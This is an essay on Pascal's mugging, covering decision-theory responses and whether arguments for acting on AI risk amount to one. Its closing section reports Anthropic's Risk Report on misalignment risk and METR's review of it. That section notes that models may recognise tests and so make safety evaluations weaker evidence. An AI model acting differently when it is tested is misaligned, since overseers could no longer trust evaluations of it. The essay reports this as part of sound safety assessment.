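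In Russell's example, Pascal's prior for the true log odds has a mean of −16 and a standard deviation of 2, and his errors have a standard deviation of 3. According to Russell, Pascal should cut an estimate of 10⁻¹² by a factor of 225. That cut would be enough for him to refuse an offer that seemed to return 100 times its cost, but not one that seemed to return 1,000 times. But he should raise an estimate of 10⁻²⁰ by a factor of about 1,500.

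These factors don't seem to follow from the assumptions. Combining the prior with an estimate of −12 gives a bell curve centred on −14.8 with a standard deviation of about 1.7. The centre is almost 600 times lower than the estimate, but the spread is so wide that the mean probability is about 1,500 times higher than the centre, so the expected probability is about 2.6 × 10⁻¹², slightly above the estimate. By the same calculation, Pascal should cut an estimate of 10⁻¹⁰ by a factor of about 9, not Russell's 5,000 or so, and raise an estimate of 10⁻²⁰ by a factor of about 900,000. Pascal should still lower surprisingly high estimates and raise surprisingly low ones, as Russell says, but the correction protects him much less.

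Neither set of figures can justify refusing every offer the mugger might make. However unreliable Pascal's estimate is, at worst it gives him no information, and he returns to the average probability he started with. Because that average is above zero, the discount is always finite, and a large enough offer can overcome it. Pascal could refuse every offer only if the probability fell quickly enough as the offer grew, as Baumann wanted, and Russell's models don't include that effect.

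The correction is more useful when nobody is adjusting the stakes to offset it. Arnauld imagines future donors choosing between nets that protect children from deadly fevers and a speculative project that might help far more people. If the donors are likely to overestimate the project's tiny chance of success, they should reduce its expected value before comparing it with the nets. A finite reduction may well change their choice.

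### Doubting the rule itself

Pascal might instead doubt that he should maximise expected value. Ord and colleagues wrote that their own method could go wrong only through "a flaw in decision theory itself, which would be very big news". But their method needs only a weak form of decision theory, in which a risk is at least as bad as its expected loss. The mugger needs Pascal to apply expected value to gains too, however improbable or large. Someone can worry about a one-in-a-million risk to the planet without agreeing to treat gains that way.

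The alternatives have serious problems too. *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2020) describes a dying man with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives 10 years with a probability of 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with a probability of 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies the prize by ten and lowers the probability by only 0.1%. After 50,000 swaps, the man has a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years that works with a probability below 10⁻²¹, and he soon dies.

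Any way of ranking such gambles has at least one of three unwelcome properties:

- **Recklessness**, which other philosophers call fanaticism: for any sure benefit and any probability above zero, however tiny, there is some finite prize so large that the tiny chance of winning it is better than the sure benefit.
- **Timidity**: for any percentage reduction in probability, however small, there is some prize at some probability that no larger finite prize can beat once its probability is lower by that percentage.
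- **Non-transitivity**: some option A is better than B, and B is better than C, but A is not better than C.

If each swap is an improvement and "better than" is transitive, the final ticket must be better than the first. Pascal can refuse the mugger by being timid or by giving up transitivity. Beckstead and Thomas mostly leave non-transitivity to others, but it has a clear drawback, because someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A might pay for each swap and end up where they started.

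A simple way to be timid is to limit utility, as de Blanc suggested, so that the mugger can't promise enough to make up for a tiny probability. But the limit also affects gambles with ordinary odds. Suppose 10¹⁰ happy years come very close to the limit. Then a coin toss that gives 10¹⁰ happy years on heads and one hour of misery on tails is better than one that gives 10⁸⁰ happy years on heads and two hours of misery on tails. If the limit applies to the good in the whole world, the value of ending extreme poverty could depend on how well life has gone in distant galaxies, since enough happiness there would leave little room for improvement. Yudkowsky's mugger threatens to kill people, so resisting him requires a limit on how bad things can get. Beyond some point, additional victims would then hardly matter.

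### Ignoring tiny probabilities

Pascal can leave utility unlimited and treat probabilities below some threshold as zero. As *Some thoughts on fanaticism* recounts, Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed this in 1714, and Bradley Monton defended a version of it in 2019 under the name "Nicolausian discounting". Monton sets his threshold at about 5 × 10⁻¹⁶, or one in two quadrillion. Bostrom's Pascal could then keep his wallet, because the probability he assigns, 10⁻¹⁶, is below the threshold.

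Argument-failure reasoning can reverse that verdict. In the earlier example, Pascal allowed for a flaw in his reasons for disbelief, which gave him a minimum probability of 10⁻¹⁵. That is twice Monton's threshold, so the offer counts in full and Pascal has to pay. A threshold helps only if he can tell whether a probability is above or below it, and estimates this small may be wrong by several orders of magnitude.

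The result can also depend on how Pascal divides up the possibilities. Hiller and Hasan's mugger points out that the chance that he will knock Pascal out in any particular quadrillionth of a second is minuscule, but Pascal would be foolish to ignore all of those chances and stay where he is. Barrington argues in *Deontological decision theory* (2022) that ignoring even extremely remote possibilities comes at "a hefty cost" to rational decision-making.

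Beckstead and Thomas suggest a repair called tail discounting, which ranks a gamble's outcomes from worst to best and ignores those at either end, except to break ties. An outcome is in the upper tail if the total probability of doing at least that well is no greater than the threshold. This no longer depends on how finely anyone divides the outcomes, but the threshold still produces strange results. A chance just below it of improving 10⁸⁰ lives is no better than a chance just above it of improving one life. And a tiny chance just above the threshold still beats any sure benefit if the prize is large enough. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise version of discounting leads either to verdicts much like the fanatic's or to circular preferences, and that letting the threshold vary with context doesn't help.

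### Can Pascal simply be a fanatic?

He could accept fanaticism and pay. Beckstead and Thomas think the intuition against fanaticism may be less trustworthy than it seems, because in any realistic case people also wonder whether they are being tricked or hallucinating. Karnofsky similarly noticed that refusing seems obviously right in the alley, but much less so if the mugger's probability is known to be reliable. Perhaps people object to the bad evidence and mistake this for an objection to long odds.

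But fanaticism causes trouble even when the probabilities are known for certain. The St Petersburg gamble gives a 1/2 chance of winning 2 units of utility, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite and the gamble is better than any finite prize. Yet the gamble always pays a finite prize, so it is better than every outcome it could have. Beckstead and Thomas show that a similar gamble exists for any fanatical view, even one that doesn't use expected utility.

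Fanatics also struggle to ignore infinite prizes. If a tiny chance of some finite prize is better than a sure benefit, the same chance of an infinite prize must be better still. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a civilisation that could build a utopia but spends nearly everything on looking for a way to create infinite value, because it can never be certain that none exists. Hiller and Hasan would answer that remote possibilities on either side cancel out. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* replies that it would be "suspiciously convenient" if they always cancelled exactly, so a fanatic would have to keep looking for small differences.

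### Unsure which theory is right

Since every option has such costs, Pascal might reasonably divide his confidence among several. Beckstead and Thomas show that this can turn him into a fanatic anyway. They consider someone who is unsure which theory of value is correct, where each theory ranks gambles by expected utility on its own scale. The person also ranks gambles by expected utility, and prefers one gamble to another whenever every theory ranks it at least as high and at least one ranks it higher. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi then implies that the person's utility scale is a weighted sum of the theories' scales, with every weight above zero:

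u = α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + … + αₙuₙ

If one of those scales has no upper limit, the sum has none either, unless the terms cancel exactly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Pascal gives a weight of 0.999 to a scale with a limit and 0.001 to one that counts one unit for each happy day, without limit. The wallet is worth one unit on both. At a probability of 10⁻¹⁶, an offer of 10²⁰ days adds 0.001 × 10⁻¹⁶ × 10²⁰ = 10 units from the unlimited scale alone, so he hands over the wallet.

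However, the argument doesn't cover every kind of doubt. It requires each theory to use expected utility, so it doesn't directly apply to someone torn between expected utility and ignoring small probabilities. It also uses expected utility to settle the disagreement between theories, and someone who doubts that rule when facing the mugger may doubt it here too. Beckstead and Thomas accept that their result could count as an objection to settling the disagreement this way.

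They mention two alternatives. One is to deny that any interesting rules govern how a person's preferences should reflect uncertainty about value. The other is "My Favourite Theory", which is to act on whichever theory seems most likely to be true. Under that approach, if Pascal were choosing only between a limited and an unlimited scale, he would keep his wallet when he was 51% confident in the limit and hand it over at 49%.

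## Is the case for acting on AI risk a Pascal's mugging?

By 2013, Yudkowsky regretted having coined the phrase "Pascal's mugging". He complained in *Pascal's Muggle* that it had come to mean the feeling of being mugged that some people get when a charity describes enormous stakes, whether or not its chance of success is low. His original worry was about numbers like 3^^^^3, which are far larger than anything in the known universe.

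Critics still call AI-risk advocacy a Pascal's mugging. In *Pascal's Mugging and AI Safety*, Bram Cohen makes this charge against a prominent kind of "AI doomsaying". He imagines a mugger who claims to be an alien in need. Cohen would gladly help a real alien, but he couldn't use anything he gave a con artist to help a real alien later, so he asks for evidence first.

In April 2026, the writer Cory Doctorow appeared on a panel in Montreal with Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who now runs a project to build safe AI as a public good. Bengio insisted that the mere possibility of dangerous superhuman AI made it irresponsible not to take precautions. In *A Pascal's Wager for AI Doomers* (2026), Doctorow called this "an AI-inflected version of Pascal's wager" and asked how anyone would know when they had lost the bet. By his count, people have spent more than $1.4 trillion on AI, and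 he argued that if another $3 trillion doesn't produce superhuman AI, believers can still ask for more.

That is a good question for investors in AI. It has less force against Bengio, who wants to make AI safe and, by Doctorow's own account, is "very certain" that superhuman AI is coming. Doctorow doesn't think current techniques will lead to intelligence. The two men disagree about how likely the danger is, and neither is relying on a tiny probability.

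### Which probability is tiny?

Critics who call something a Pascal's mugging don't always say which probability they have in mind. It could be the probability that AI causes a catastrophe, that a large programme of research and regulation prevents one, or that one person's donation or career does. It could also be the probability that humanity's future is so long and populous that protecting it outweighs everything else.

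Thornley (2026), in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, shows why the chance of a bad outcome and the chance that acting will prevent it need to be assessed separately. Suppose everyone knows that God will flip a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven or everyone to hell. A stranger in an alley offers to make the coin land on heaven in exchange for Pascal's wallet. The chance of hell is 50%, but this is still a Pascal's mugging, because the stranger almost certainly can't affect the coin and so Pascal's payment is very unlikely to make a difference.

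*Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (Balfour 2021) builds a mugging out of the literature on existential risk. In a pub, a stranger tells a descendant of Pascal that a secret organisation is about to release a plague that will wipe out humanity. The stranger says that the brewery that makes the pub's ale also develops vaccines, and will finish one in time only if it can find another £2 for its electricity bill, so Pascal must buy the stranger a pint. Pascal gives the plague a probability of one in a billion and, if the plague is real, gives the pint a one in a million chance of stopping it, for a combined probability of 10⁻¹⁵. But the Earth may stay habitable for a billion years, and with a billion people alive at any time, about 10¹⁶ people could still live, so the pint would save ten lives in expectation.

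Pascal objects that there is a 99% chance something else will wipe out humanity later. The pint is still worth a tenth of a life. The mugger converts this into 200 days, and Pascal buys the pint. The correct figure is 2,000 days, since the mugger assumes 20,000 days per life.

This mugger takes his figure for the size of the future from published estimates, so he needs no magic. He also warns Pascal that the same reasoning will apply to his everyday choices. For example, driving to one shop rather than another slightly changes the chance of crashing into an envoy who is about to broker a peace treaty. Pascal counters with an equally silly story in which the shop's calming blue packaging prevents a politician's rash decision. The mugger replies, as Yudkowsky did, that the probabilities won't match exactly, so Pascal will have to spend his life comparing them.

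The probability of the catastrophe matters as one factor in the calculation. If the plague had a 10% chance of being real, the pint would have a one in 10 million chance of saving humanity. With eight billion people alive today, that is 800 lives saved in expectation, not counting future people, and buying the pint would seem quite sensible.

### How likely is a catastrophe?

Yudkowsky answers the charge by arguing that Pascal's wager fails because its probability is low, and that high stakes alone don't make a probability low. The philosopher Price (2023) makes a similar point in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, responding to an editorial in *Nature* that dismissed warnings of AI catastrophe as "fearmongering narratives". He defends the rule that the worse a possible disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial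 aviation, about one per 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI.

A mugger could exploit that rule by claiming ever bigger disasters. Price accepts that this is a reasonable worry, and says people will have to rely on experts to decide which claims deserve attention. But he doesn't think the worry is relevant to AI, where the claimed probabilities are "very far from tiny".

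In *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, Ozy Brennan describes asking people who work in AI safety, for a magazine article, how likely humanity is to go extinct in the next decade. They gave answers like 10%, 20% or 50%, and sometimes 99%. Nobody said the chance was one in a sextillion but still worth acting on. Brennan's own guess was about 1%, which is roughly the share of people with red hair.

This was an informal poll of a self-selected group. As Brennan points out, people who look at the evidence and expect extinction get jobs trying to prevent it, and people who don't expect it do something else. Someone whose colleagues say 99% may also come to see 50% as moderate. The answers are good evidence that AI safety workers don't see themselves as betting on tiny probabilities, but weak evidence about the risk itself.

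*Red teaming existential risk from AI* argues that forecasts more than about five years ahead are almost useless for policy because nobody can tell how accurate they are. It also argues that any estimate should start from a base rate of zero, since humanity has never gone extinct. But past survival is poor evidence of safety, as Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out about particle colliders, and nobody had advanced AI during the period the base rate covers.

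The objection that the forecasts are unreliable is harder to answer. Price says that decision-makers often have only rough expert judgements, and that doing nothing is also a choice. The engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 had no large statistical trials either. NASA's managers said they aimed for a risk of one catastrophic failure in 100,000, while NASA engineers later estimated the risk at about one in 100.

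Doubt about the argument behind a 10% estimate also lowers the estimate less than one might expect. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1% risk of catastrophe if it is. By the formula that Ord and colleagues use, the risk is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.019, or 1.9%. Even if there were no risk when the argument is flawed, the overall risk would still be 1%. Under that assumption, a sceptic would have to be more than 99.999% sure that the argument is flawed to get the risk below one in a million.

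### What a billion dollars might buy

Spending money on a serious risk is worthwhile only if it can reduce the risk. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who defend longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future should be a top moral priority, suggest that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending has at least a one in 100,000 chance of averting an existential catastrophe from AI. Cycling 35 miles or driving 500 miles carries about a one in a million risk of death, and people don't consider it fanatical to wear a bicycle helmet. *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian* likewise argues that people routinely act on one-in-a-million risks and that risks at least this likely shouldn't raise worries about Pascal's mugging.

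If the catastrophe would kill everyone, a one in 100,000 chance of averting it would save an expected 80,000 of the eight billion people alive today. At a cost of $1 billion, that is $12,500 per life. This doesn't count anyone in the future.

A single donor's chance of averting the catastrophe is much smaller. If it is proportional to the money given, a $5 donation has a 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ chance. This is a hundred times the threshold below which Monton would ignore a probability, though it sounds Pascalian. A donation of five cents would have a chance equal to the threshold.

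If the whole programme is worth funding, it would be odd to call every donation to it a mugging. Yudkowsky has argued that in any large effort, one more dollar can raise the chance of success only slightly, and that the effort is a Pascal's wager only if it is very unlikely to succeed as a whole. A reader of Thornley's post likewise pointed out that many small actions can add up to a significant change. This defence doesn't work for the stranger in the alley, because he would be no more likely to control God's coin if more people paid him. Thornley himself thinks an individual's chance of making a difference is high enough, since almost anyone is only a few acquaintances away from a president or the head of an AI company.

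But the estimate that the programme cuts the risk by one in 100,000 is also a judgement, and allowing for the chance that it is wrong can turn an expected benefit into an expected harm. The risk of a catastrophe can't be less than zero, but a programme can increase it, for instance if safety research helps companies build dangerous systems sooner. Suppose, to use invented figures, that there is a 10% chance that the estimate is right, and that otherwise the spending raises the risk by two in a million. The expected reduction in risk is then 0.1 × 10⁻⁵ − 0.9 × 2 × 10⁻⁶ = −8 × 10⁻⁷, which means that the spending raises the risk in expectation. A donor therefore needs some reason to think the programme helps.

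### "Just a 1% chance"

Many longtermists also count the people who could live in the future, which makes the numbers astronomical again. A reader of Brennan's essay argued that critics see the Pascal's wager in this step. The small probability is the chance that the future will contain septillions of people, and a high risk of extinction makes it even smaller.

The philosopher David Thorstad made a related argument in 2022. If the risk of extinction stayed at 20% per century, humanity could expect to last only about five more centuries, so preventing one catastrophe would save very little of the imagined future. Preventing it is astronomically valuable only if humanity is in a "time of perils", when the risk is high but will soon become very low and stay there. Thorstad concluded that this hypothesis is probably false.

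Chappell (2025), in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*, replied that "probably false" isn't enough to rule out high stakes. He cited Ord and colleagues' point that the chance of a flawed argument can outweigh a tiny probability estimate, and applied it to low estimates of the value at stake. Suppose a donor is 99% confident in a model on which a donation saves one life, and gives 1% to a model on which it saves a million. The donation's expected value is about 10,000 lives, nearly all of them from the less likely model. Chappell argued that a single credible model with enormous stakes is therefore enough to make the expected stakes high, unless another model has comparable stakes in the opposite direction.

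In December 2025, Thorstad answered that people have to argue for that 1%. He argues that most of the countless rival claims anyone could make about the far future must have tiny probabilities, just as each lottery ticket has a tiny chance of winning. As an example, he invents a "time of carols", in which everyone is tied up and forced to listen to endless Christmas carols, and says he would readily put its probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

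The time of perils is more plausible than that, partly because people want humanity to survive and will work for it. But the versions that produce astronomical values combine several strong claims. The risk must be roughly 10 to 20% this century, fall by a factor of at least 10,000 within a few centuries, and then stay low for a million or even a billion years. Thorstad doesn't find it obvious that we should give the combination a probability as high as 1%, or even 10⁻¹⁵.

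He also objects to longtermists asking for one small probability after another. They may ask for a small probability that the time of perils is real, another that the future population will be enormous, and another that fanaticism is correct. Eight independent claims at 1% each have a joint probability of 10⁻¹⁶, which is below Monton's threshold of 5 × 10⁻¹⁶. At that probability, the 10¹⁶ future lives in Balfour's pub have an expected value of only one life.

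But the claims may not be independent. A civilisation that has become very safe has more time to grow, so anyone who accepts the time of perils hypothesis should find a huge population more likely. And some longtermists imagine 10⁵² future people, which still leaves 10³⁶ after multiplying by 10⁻¹⁶. Thorstad's multiplication works best against people who ignore tiny probabilities or expect a smaller future.

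One of Chappell's readers argued that people who believe in a vast future are the overconfident ones, because they must be nearly certain that humanity would survive, say, its hundredth century from now. The reader then withdrew the objection. For the expected future to be vast, the risk in the Nth century only has to fall in proportion to 1/N. That is not a wild assumption, since surviving N centuries is evidence that the risk is low. If the chance of lasting N centuries is also 1/N, the expected length of the future is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … centuries, a sum that grows without limit.

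But that sum grows extremely slowly. If the future ends after a billion years, or 10 million centuries, the sum is only about 17 centuries. To get an astronomical value within that time, a longtermist has to assume a much lower risk or a much larger population, and Thorstad wants evidence for both.

Chappell responded that Thorstad had misread him. He said the 1% was an illustration and that he wasn't arguing for any particular probability. He was warning against calculating expected value from only the most likely model, which he thought Thorstad's 2022 paper appeared to do. He accepts that people can dismiss a claim if they sincerely find its probability negligible, and is inclined to dismiss Pascal's mugger for that reason. Thorstad answered that his academic readers already understand expected value, and that he prefers to let them judge how improbable the hypothesis is.

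Chappell is right that a hypothesis can matter a great deal even if it is probably false. But his rule applies only to credible models, and the two of them disagree about whether this one is. The formula from Ord and colleagues can't resolve this disagreement, because it takes the probabilities as inputs.

### Accepting the conclusion but not the argument

AI companies now publish arguments that their systems are safe enough. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which models pursue goals their developers didn't intend, was low as of July. The argument rests on eight claims. One is that the models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that is both pervasive and unknown to Anthropic. The company gives four reasons for this claim, including its experience with earlier models and its tests of the current ones. It acknowledges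 that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. If they do, good test results are weaker evidence, and several parts of the argument could fail together.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but they found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They agreed with its conclusion mainly because of the models' limited capabilities, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. Their review was fairly light and used only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but made no redactions.

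In Ord and colleagues' terms, the reviewers doubted A, the soundness of Anthropic's argument, but still thought X, a catastrophe, was unlikely, because they had another argument based on what the models could not do. That argument will weaken as models improve. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating AI research.
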